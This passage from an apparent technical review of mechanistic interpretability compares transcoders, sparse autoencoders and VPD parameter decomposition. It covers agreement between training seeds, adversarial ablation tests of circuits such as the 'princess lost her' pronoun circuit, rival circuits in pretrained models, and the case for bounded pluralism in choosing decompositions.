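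With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately. Adding a skip connection reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what a transcoder learns lowers its loss without mattering to the model's behaviour. The comparison isn't quite even, because they trained the neurons' correction partly on the model's predictions, while a standard transcoder trains only on the layer's output.

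They also tested how well a single neuron or latent can detect a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language. The score is the chance that it ranks a text with the property above one without it. Over 113 such tasks, neurons matched or beat the transcoder on all eight models. On Gemma 2 2B, neurons scored 0.851 and a skip transcoder scored 0.780. Transcoders did better on specific word pairs such as "social security". For about three quarters of 1,500 pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained the pair, but this almost never happened for neurons.

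### Which transcoder latents come back

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders, which are meant to replace a layer's neurons with sparser parts, often do so only partially in later layers. Many transcoder latents have an encoder and a decoder that both closely match those of a single neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. (Neurons in these models can be positive or negative, so each one counts as two directions.) Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, these neuron-like latents make up 6% of a public transcoder's dictionary but 58% of latent firings. In Gemma 3 27B, they make up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of firings.

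To see which latents recur across training runs, researchers trained pairs of top-k transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed within each pair. They counted a latent as shared if the other run had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

| Latents in dictionary | Shared between seeds | Share of dictionary | Neuron-like, among shared |
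|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of shared latents. SAEs trained from different seeds also share a smaller fraction of their latents as dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching latents fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 54.5% with 32,768, though k also doubled. So training against the layer's output instead of its input doesn't generally make different seeds learn the same latents. The latents that reliably recur across transcoder runs are mostly the neurons, which can be read from the weights without training a transcoder.

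The latents that recur also match the layer's computation better. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the real layer's, treating each matrix as one long vector. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron-like latents alone, and about 0.05 for all the others. The result for the neuron-like latents isn't surprising, since a copy of a neuron has roughly that neuron's derivatives. The result for the other latents is more informative, because they make up most of the dictionary but account for almost none of the layer's response to small changes in its input.

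Part of the low agreement may come from latents that training hardly changed, rather than from many different dictionaries being equally good. In a top-k transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder vectors of latents that weren't neuron-like still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values. Suppose two runs learn the same direction, but each keeps part of its random start. If both learned vectors have a similarity above about 0.55 with their starting values, they can't reach 0.7 with each other, because the leftover parts are unrelated. The similarities with the starting values were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, so this would rule out a match for a little under half of these latents.

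These runs used about 490 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose's SAE study, and longer training might move the latents further from their starting values. Alternatively, the latents may stay near those values because moving them would barely change the loss, in which case the loss does allow many dictionaries. The result also depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU transcoders, most latents that still fired had moved well away from their starting values, and a substantial number recurred between seeds without being neuron-like. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't work out what those recurring latents are.

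Changing the starting values gives clearer evidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski started each latent's encoder at a neuron's direction plus a little noise, and otherwise trained the transcoder in the same way. It reached the same loss faster, but 92% of its latents ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Two very different dictionaries therefore meet the transcoder criterion about equally well.

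The same experiment shows how agreement between runs can come from the optimiser. If all transcoders were initialised at the neurons, runs with different seeds would presumably agree much more often, even though the loss would not distinguish between dictionaries any better. DeepMind's SAEs shared a seed, which had a similar effect. Agreement between runs is therefore stronger evidence when their starting points differ more.

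### The size of a VPD decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD splits its parts further when given more subcomponents. Their main run gave the 67-million-parameter model 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, and three other runs had half, twice and four times as many. They counted a subcomponent as used if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, with roughly the same sparsity and reconstruction. Transcoders with 4,000 latents and with 32,000 latents used nearly all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern on toy models and on a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

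The figure of 9,972 subcomponents in use, given earlier, also comes from the main run but uses a different threshold, an average causal importance above one in a million. The first count, of subcomponents active on more than one token in a million, presumably ignores faint activity, perhaps anything below the 0.1 cutoff that the researchers use elsewhere. If it included every nonzero importance, it would be at least 9,972, because no importance exceeds 1 and a subcomponent with an average above one in a million must therefore be active on more than one token in a million. The researchers say that counting activations is unreliable because many subcomponents have tiny ones that mean nothing. They prefer average importance, which usually shows a sharp gap between used and unused subcomponents.

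The subcomponents in use can't add up to the network's weights. VPD decomposes 24 matrices, each with a rank of up to 768. Trained matrices normally have full rank, in which case rebuilding all 24 takes at least 18,432 rank-one pieces, or 768 per matrix. The query matrix of one attention layer has only 15 subcomponents in use. The rest of the weights are in the remainder and in subcomponents that are almost never important. So in practice, too, requiring everything to sum to the weights does little to constrain the pieces people study.

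A stable count is good evidence against the runaway splitting seen in transcoders, but much weaker evidence that the runs found the same parts. Every rotated split of the 2-by-2 identity matrix has two parts, so a method that picked a new rotation each time would return two parts on every run, even though the parts themselves would differ. The count also depends on the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a weaker frequency penalty tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions.

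### How well the VPD parts reproduce the model

The main VPD run reproduces the model's predictions almost perfectly when every subcomponent is kept, and noticeably less well when only the important ones are. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on held-out text, without the remainder components. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

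| What stays in the network | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks do better than removing the unimportant subcomponents because they leave half of each in place on average. The loss of 2.94 means the reduced network gives the correct next token about 20% less probability than the original does, on a geometric average. The compute figure makes this gap look worse because the last part of a model's training brings only small improvements. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a compute figure of 10% for an SAE with 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4, but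 they warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

The researchers also replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with VPD's important subcomponents or with transcoders, and measured the increase in loss. The increase was smaller with VPD at every level of sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train on each layer's output separately. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared.

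With this training, the result depended heavily on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on original activations, and by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested with accumulated errors. Those trained with accumulated errors raised the loss by as little as 0.32 when tested with accumulated errors, and by 1.6 to 2.2 when tested on original activations. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

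The transcoders seem to have learned to correct one another's errors, which improves the output but isn't part of what the original layers do. A good match to the output is therefore poor evidence that each transcoder computes what its original layer does. VPD's steadier results are better evidence, although its training already applies masks to random subsets of the matrices, which is close to what both tests do. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well on interpretability as ordinary transcoders' latents, and better than the latents of transcoders trained on the final output. VPD's developers ran all of these comparisons.

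### Agreement between VPD runs

An appendix to the VPD paper compares five runs that differ only in their seed. For each part in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the part in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. They did the same for transcoders with about 4,000 latents and k = 16, some trained on each layer's output ("local") and others on the model's final output ("end-to-end").

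| Parts compared | Average best cosine | Same measure before training |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, local | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, local | 0.61 | – |
| Transcoders, end-to-end | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, end-to-end | 0.35 | – |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 | – |

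The 0.28 for whole subcomponents is lower than the 0.48 and 0.52 above it mostly because it combines them. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their read directions times the cosine between their write directions, and 0.48 × 0.52 is 0.25. The 0.28 is still far above the 0.01 that untrained subcomponents reach by chance.

Still, the agreement is low. Paulo and Belrose's rule requires a cosine of at least 0.7 for both vectors, so the cosine between whole subcomponents would be at least 0.49. With an average of 0.28, at most 58% of subcomponents could pass, and the true share is probably much lower. We can't tell from the average alone whether a quarter of the subcomponents recur almost exactly or nearly all of them recur loosely. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the average similarity and the share of latents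 above 0.7 for its SAEs, and the same figures for VPD would help distinguish these cases.

The low similarity also weakens another test for splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues counted the parts of a small decomposition that match more than one part of a larger one, where a match is a cosine above 0.5 between output vectors. They found that 57% of transcoder latents and 2.7% of VPD subcomponents did. But a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit. If the average best match between two runs of the same size is about 0.5, many subcomponents probably have no match. The share with exactly one match would be a better measure.

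Runs might disagree for a harmless reason: they find the same groups of subcomponents but split each group along different axes, as with the rotated splits of the identity matrix. Comparing whole groups should then give much higher agreement, but agreement rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. This doesn't rule out the harmless explanation, because the grouping method has its own random steps and depends on the rank penalty α, so two runs could group the same subcomponents differently.

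Ordinary local transcoders agree most across runs, at 0.81, but that may not make them the better decomposition. They have to reproduce everything each layer writes, including interference that later layers ignore, so their runs may agree partly because they copy the same irrelevant details. They may also agree because some of their latents copy neurons. The model has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so a transcoder with about 4,000 latents has room for nearly all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't check for this, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results come from a different model. The much lower agreement on Gemma doesn't contradict the 0.81, since those dictionaries were at least eight times larger and the rule required a match in both vectors.

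VPD has no loss on each layer's activations but still reproduces them fairly well, with an error of 0.41 compared with 0.33 for a run trained on them directly. The lack of this loss may therefore not be why VPD's agreement is lower. Whether runs with the loss would agree more is unknown, because the table has no seed comparison for them.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these similarities matter. They suspect that networks contain so many equivalent solutions that a whole space of decompositions could be mechanistically faithful, and they consider agreement between runs desirable but less important than faithfulness. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the most direct way to show that VPD's criteria narrow the choice to a few decompositions. If the five runs score about equally well, the seed results show that the criteria don't narrow it to one in practice.

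Matching parts one to one may understate what two runs have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable SAE latents still covered the same subspace. Li tested the connections between latents by comparing attribution graphs, which map how strongly each latent influences later ones, from ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds. Pairing latents one to one recovered 22% of the other run's graph, measured by squared connection strength, while rewriting each latent's vectors as a combination of a few from the other run recovered 57%.

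Published graphs usually show only a small selection of latents, and the two runs matched less closely on these selections. Li could recover 85% of one run's selected graph from the other run's complete graph, but only 47% when the other graph was also reduced to its selected latents. The two runs contained much of the same structure, but their selected latents covered different parts of it. The same calculation on VPD's five runs could show whether they differ in the computation they describe or only in how they divide it up.

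## Ablation tests of the circuits a decomposition yields

Researchers can also test circuits built from a decomposition's parts by removing parts outside the circuit and checking whether the network still gives the same output. Very small circuits pass when all the outside parts are removed at once. These small circuits fail VPD's stricter test, in which the output must stay the same when any combination of the outside parts is removed. The circuits that do better on this test are more than ten times as large.

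### The princess's pronoun

Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their language model continues "The princess lost". In the full sentence, "The princess lost her crown", the next word is "her", and the model gives it a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit behind this prediction, they kept VPD's subcomponents fixed and trained new causal importances for this prompt alone, as low as possible while keeping "her" likely. The subcomponents that stay important form the circuit. An edge from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c has the strength

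(∂a_c/∂a_c′) · a_c′ · g_c′

where a is how strongly a subcomponent responds to the input and g is its causal importance. The derivative covers only direct effects, because the researchers block gradients through all other subcomponents.

When the only requirement was that "her" be likely with each subcomponent scaled by its importance, the resulting circuit had six subcomponents. Four carry the information that a princess is female through the first layer's MLP to the last layer's attention, which moves it to the position of "lost". The other two are in the third layer's MLP, where they respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. By itself, this circuit gives "her" a probability of 0.895. It also predicts "her" in a sentence about a lady losing her crown.

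When the researchers then let an adversary ablate the subcomponents that the circuit treats as unimportant, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. They also pruned the model again with random and adversarial ablations included in the training, and the resulting circuit was much larger.

| Circuit | Subcomponents | Scaled by importance | Random ablations | Adversarial ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
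| "her", pruned without ablation tests | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", pruned with random ablations only | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| "her", pruned with adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", pruned with adversarial ablations | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The last row is for "The prince lost his crown", where the original model gives "his" a probability of 0.512.

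The six subcomponents matter in the full model too. Removing just one of them, in the last attention layer, from the otherwise intact model changes its top prediction to "his". The small circuit leaves out whatever suppresses other predictions. With everything else removed, nothing competes with "her", but the adversary can bring back the competing pathways without the parts that normally suppress them.

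Bushnaq and colleagues take the fact that the small circuits often do their task better than the whole model as another sign of unfaithfulness. But when the adversary is absent, the 150-subcomponent circuit overshoots the model by even more. Both kinds of pruning reward a high probability for "her" rather than a match to the model's 0.586, so we should expect both to overshoot, and only the adversarial test separates them.

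Some of the difference in size may come from the penalty on importance, which had a weight of 1.0 for the six-subcomponent circuit and 0.09 for the larger one.

### The closing bracket

In the second case, the prompt is "<u,v", and the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning without adversarial ablation leaves 14 subcomponents, which predict the bracket correctly by themselves but fail completely under adversarial ablation. Pruning with adversarial ablation leaves 158, about eleven times as many, even though the penalties (0.1 and 0.05) are closer than in the first case.

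This case also includes a check that doesn't depend on the adversary. The larger circuit has five subcomponents in the output of the second attention layer, at the position of "v". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed these five from the original model, the probability of ">" dropped from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. Removing them from the circuit lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial ablation. But under the more lenient test, which simply scales the rest of the circuit by its importances, the probability stays at about 1, as if the five did nothing. Only the adversarial test therefore matches the result from the original model.

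The 158 subcomponents also show a step that the main path through the 14 leaves out. The second attention layer brings information about the open bracket to "v", which helps the third attention layer locate an opening bracket and identify its type. When the third layer's attention outputs are removed, the model still predicts a closing bracket, but no longer specifically the matching one. The probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

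Most of the 158 subcomponents seem to deal with brackets and similar markers, but a subcomponent can be necessary without carrying any information about the bracket. One in the last attention layer acts like a constant. Removing it essentially destroys the prediction, probably because many later parts need it to keep activations at their usual size. Removing that layer's other attention outputs only lowers the probability of ">" to 0.498.

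### What the stricter test costs

The adversarial test rejects all of the small circuits in these cases. It also makes the choice of parts less arbitrary. The small princess and prince circuits each keep two subcomponents that respond to "lost", but the princess circuit's are in the third layer's MLP and the prince circuit's are in the first layer's. In the larger princess circuit, the two pairs are successive links in the same pathway. A lenient test lets the pruning keep either link, while the adversarial test makes it keep both. The two larger circuits share 95 subcomponents at the same positions in the sentence.

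The drawback is that a reader can follow six subcomponents but not 150. Bushnaq and colleagues trace the two strongest pathways in the larger princess circuit and don't try to explain the rest. It is also impossible to compute the model's output from the graph alone, because an edge gives the strength of an influence for one input, not the function that produces it.

A circuit of 150 also isn't complete, since its 0.443 under attack is below the model's 0.586. That attack was weak, with only four optimisation steps, and longer attacks on the whole decomposition do far more damage. After 20 steps, the KL divergence is 0.83, which means that the words the original model predicts keep about 44% of their probability, on a geometric average. Text generated under this attack still makes some sense. After 80 steps, those words keep about 2%.

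So VPD's parts meet the any-combination criterion only against a weak adversary, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is enough to combine explanations of different inputs.

Stronger attacks during pruning would probably give even larger circuits. But the adversary here works on a single prompt, so it can exploit harmless interference, and some of the 150 subcomponents may be in the circuit only because of this. Bushnaq and colleagues think all of them probably play some role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them, but for some subcomponents that role could be only to contribute interference.

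The researchers also tried an intervention that someone might want to make in practice. They picked a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but a conventional method, training a small change to the same weight matrix, achieved the same effect with less disturbance elsewhere when fitted on 947 examples. When fitted on only ten examples, the trained change disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed the rest more. The researchers had chosen this task because the model had a few subcomponents that dealt almost only with emoticons.

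### Replacement models built from transcoders

Researchers usually test transcoder circuits by running the network with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that with cross-layer transcoders in every layer, the most likely next token matches the original model's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection.

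Researchers trace circuits in a local replacement model, built for each prompt, rather than in this version of the model. The local model copies the attention patterns and normalisation from the original run and adds a correction at each layer, equal to the difference between the layer's real output and the transcoder's. It then reproduces the original's activations exactly. Any transcoder, even a random one, would give the same match, because the corrections would make up for its errors. The match is therefore no evidence for the circuit, which should be judged by how much of the computation passes through the corrections.

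The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that come from latents or token embeddings rather than corrections, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of paths from the input tokens to the output that pass through no corrections. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports both scores on 100 prompts for several ways of choosing which latents are active.

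| Transcoder | Active latents per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k in each layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Top-k across layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

About a tenth of the input to a typical node is unexplained, but about 40% of the paths from the network's input to its output are unexplained, because errors compound along a path. If each step has a 90% chance of avoiding a correction, a five-step path has a 59% chance of avoiding corrections entirely. A circuit can therefore explain most of the input to every node and still leave many paths unexplained.

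*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much better agreement for transcoders on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where the replacement model's top prediction matches the original's 98.7% of the time. This figure is comparable with the 50% only if both replacement models ran without corrections and with attention free to change. The paper found no circuit of a certain kind in that model, and it concludes from the 98.7% match that a poor decomposition can't be the reason. That conclusion is too strong even if the replacement model ran under those conditions, because transcoders can match the output by correcting one another's errors, as the end-to-end transcoders in the VPD comparison seem to have done.

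Neither score detects the shortcut by which a cross-layer transcoder can hide a step, because the shortcut causes no reconstruction error and so adds no correction to the graph. Computing the scores also doesn't involve removing latents in different combinations.

These circuits also take the attention patterns as given, but VPD lets researchers test them. In the second attention layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent (one that helps determine which tokens each token attends to) whose removal sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. A large effect is unsurprising because this subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens, but the test shows that one subcomponent works across several heads.

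### Rival circuits in pretrained models

Méloux and colleagues studied Boolean networks small enough that they could check every circuit. Pretrained models are too large for this, so researchers have to search for rival circuits or limit themselves to a small group of parts. Several studies from 2026 do this, and they reach different conclusions about whether the rival circuits are interchangeable.

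Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that can do the Mary-and-John task when every other connection between attention heads and MLP layers is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and both rank the right name above the wrong one on every example. The circuits share 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share on average.

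When Chen and colleagues deleted one of these circuits and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. This is surprising because deleting the smaller circuit leaves all but 96 of the larger one's connections, and the larger one does the task perfectly by itself. Either the larger circuit needs some of those 96 connections, or the other remaining connections disrupt it. If they disrupt it, the larger circuit would fail an any-combination test. Restoring the 96 connections and measuring accuracy again would distinguish these explanations.

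They then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them shrank as they found more. One circuit had only three connections, and they could still find other good circuits after forbidding any one of the three. This is strong evidence against a single indispensable circuit, at least under their test. But the test only checks which of two names is more likely, and it removes everything outside the circuit in just one way.

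Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits can be versions of the same computation. The model's task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should predict D. The researchers extracted circuits separately for tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and for a mixture. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

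The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the connections found for one band also helped on the others. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits, which suggests that the search finds one of many equivalent sets of connections.

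To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests detected differences in both connections and behaviour. The main result still does not rule out differences between bands below about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

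Different search methods may explain why Makou and colleagues found a common core while Chen and colleagues found 20 GPT-2 circuits with less and less in common. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap, while Makou and colleagues ran an ordinary search that removes the connections with the smallest effects. Ordinary searches may keep finding the same core even if a search that avoids it can find a working circuit. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

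Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, instead of only the connections the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can seem to work because of connections that aren't part of it.

### Whether the rivals behave alike

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that rival circuits are not interchangeable. He varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to ablate a connection and how to score a circuit, using only settings from published work. For GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, 7,561 of 15,840 combinations of settings produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its connections.

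The median overlap of 4% is weak evidence that the circuits disagree, because they range in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit with 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000, even if the larger contains the smaller. Given the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, the median overlap would be only 5% even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one.

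Mahale's comparison of the circuits' behaviour is better evidence. He recorded which examples each circuit got right, and found that pairs of circuits agree on 60% of examples. Their accuracy alone would produce almost that much agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't functionally interchangeable.

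The meaning of a low kappa depends on how well the circuits do the task. A third of them have just 10 connections and are right about 51% of the time, which is roughly chance. Two circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero, but neither explains how the model does the task. The most accurate circuits are right on about 95% of examples, so two of them would agree on 90.5% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. For these circuits, a low kappa means they make their few mistakes on different examples. GPT-2 Small does this task well, so most of those mistakes probably come from what each circuit leaves out.

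Mahale's result is therefore compatible with Makou and colleagues', since circuits can perform equally well on average, and even share a core, while failing on different inputs. Whether such circuits are interchangeable depends on the use. Either might do for describing how a model usually copies a sequence, but if only one reproduces a particular decision, that difference matters for explaining the decision.

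To study the second use, Mahale turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, such as which layers are mainly responsible for the behaviour. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, names early layers, and the next, from 28%, names late ones. Two randomly chosen circuits give different statements 73% of the time, and 27% of the time when they are the same size and the statement doesn't mention size. Circuits of the same size give more consistent statements than random sets of connections do, so they carry some information about the model.

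### All subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested smaller groups exhaustively. Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons and overwrote them with their values on a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

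Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, four were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

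These alternatives don't have to be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so a subset changes the answer once its combined effect is large enough. If a model is already close to changing its answer, many different subsets will change it. The number of alternative circuits therefore depends partly on how confident the model is.

A separate experiment shows that the choice of ablation can mislead. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. The neurons had nearly the same value on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on rather than information about a particular city. Chen and colleagues'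 circuits, which must work with all other connections at zero, may likewise include some connections only because they supply such constants.

These studies mostly use parts that the architecture provides, such as attention heads, MLP layers and neurons. With learned parts, there can be several decompositions and several circuits within each, but much less work has tested this. Li compares SAE attribution graphs across different seeds, but does not compare rival circuits for the same prediction within a single dictionary.

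Chen and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt to VPD. One could prune a second time on the princess prompt, again under adversarial ablation, with a penalty on reusing the 150 subcomponents of the first circuit. Two circuits that share no subcomponents could both pass the any-combination test only if each kept "her" likely however the other was ablated. Finding such a pair would show that the network has redundant circuits, not just that the test is too easy to pass.

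## Whether the choice of criteria brings the plurality back

If several decompositions of the same network can pass a computation-level test, you might conclude that people can decompose a network however they like. A more moderate position is bounded pluralism. On this view, a network may have several acceptable decompositions, but an acceptable one has to explain the computation, and many that reconstruct the activations don't. The argument for it has four premises:

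1. Many decompositions reconstruct a network's activations about equally well.
2. Reconstructing the activations isn't enough to explain how the network computes.
3. Many decompositions that reconstruct the activations fail to explain the computation.
4. Once researchers have fixed a test of whether a decomposition explains the computation, the network determines which ones pass.

### How well the premises hold up

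The comparisons between training seeds support the first premise well.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a reason to accept the second. It adopts three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property, such as being blue. The activations must carry information about blueness. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Copying the information into an input that isn't blue must also make the network more likely to treat that input as blue. Reconstruction is relevant to the first condition at most, while the other two require experiments on the network. Someone could ignore those two if they only wanted to detect blue things and not to explain the network.

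The third premise is more complicated, because a decomposition can fail by making false predictions or by being longer than necessary. Olah's memorising latent makes false predictions because it has the wrong derivatives, so it gives wrong outputs for inputs close to the memorised one. Nine colour-and-shape latents correctly describe a neuron that responds to anything blue, but they need three connections where one would do.

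Parameter decomposition chooses between splits of the weights almost entirely by length. Any split that sums exactly to the original weights passes every ablation test if you mark every part as important on every input, because there is nothing left to ablate. A split fails only when it marks too few parts as important, and you can always fix that by marking more. Even the lookup table for the identity matrix passes once all three of its parts count as important. So the ablation tests don't rule out any of these splits by themselves. They determine how many parts each split needs, and the preference for fewer and simpler parts then decides between the splits.

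Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an extreme case of a true explanation that is too long. For any input, you can write down every step of the network's arithmetic. This amounts to a formal proof of the network's output, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

The word "many" in the third premise is also hard to verify. Constructed examples show that failures are easy to produce, but not what fraction of equally good reconstructions fail. Researchers could estimate this fraction for a language model by training many SAEs to the same reconstruction error and giving each the same computation-level test.

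As for the fourth premise, results do sometimes go against the people who chose the test. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the adversarial test, and their published decomposition does badly on it after 40 steps. But the premise also assumes that the network has separable parts. They write that components with all the properties they want would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, though they add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since a network that did couldn't be split into working parts.

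Their results give this assumption some support. On an average token, about 2% of the subcomponents in use are important. If the network had no separable parts, we would expect a strict test to mark nearly everything as important on every input. But keeping only the important subcomponents noticeably worsens the model's predictions, and the decomposition withstands only weak attacks. With a tolerance this loose, some of the sparsity may come from dropping many small contributions that the network uses.

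### The choices inside the criteria

One objection to bounded pluralism is that researchers choose the criteria, including the measure of simplicity, the tolerance, the data and the kind of ablation. Different choices could let different decompositions pass. For example, the better split of the identity matrix depends on the data, as we saw earlier.

The measure of simplicity is the hardest to justify. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that interpretability should aim for the shortest description, but ask what it should describe. In SAEs, it describes the activations by listing the active latents and their strengths. In VPD, it describes the weights that matter on each input. They want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn inputs into outputs, and call the length of the weight description merely a proxy for this. Lacking a principled measure of simplicity, they rely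 on the rank limit and the frequency penalty, and say these may fail in ways that nobody has noticed yet.

The coloured shapes show how much can depend on the measure, though this calculation isn't from the VPD paper. Suppose each latent is either on or off, and naming one of C latents takes log₂C bits. Describing an input with the six-latent dictionary means naming two latents, which takes 2 log₂6, or 5.17 bits. With the nine-latent dictionary it means naming only one, which takes log₂9, or 3.17 bits, so this dictionary saves 2 bits per input. If the next layer uses only colour, the nine latents need extra connections and extra dictionary entries, but these need describing only once. With enough inputs, the nine-latent dictionary gives the shorter total description, even though the layer doesn't use shape.

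Every input has exactly one of three colours and one of three shapes, so the description can instead name one of each. This takes log₂3 + log₂3 bits, which is also 3.17. Both dictionaries now need the same number of bits per input, and the six-latent one gives the shorter total description because it has fewer entries and connections. Describing the two groups takes a few bits, but far fewer than three extra vectors would. The network is the same in both calculations, and only the way of writing the description has changed.

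The tolerance is also a choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry's Koan, a maxim named after Dmitry Vaintrob, that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add, crediting Nora Belrose, that one must also choose a metric for precision. The right choices depend on the purpose. For example, a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than rough steering does.

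Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a way to make the tolerance less arbitrary. For each subcomponent, a trained network would predict how accurate a description has to be before that subcomponent is needed, instead of assigning it a single importance. The same decomposition could then provide a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one. Readers could see how the explanation changes with the tolerance instead of accepting the value its authors picked.

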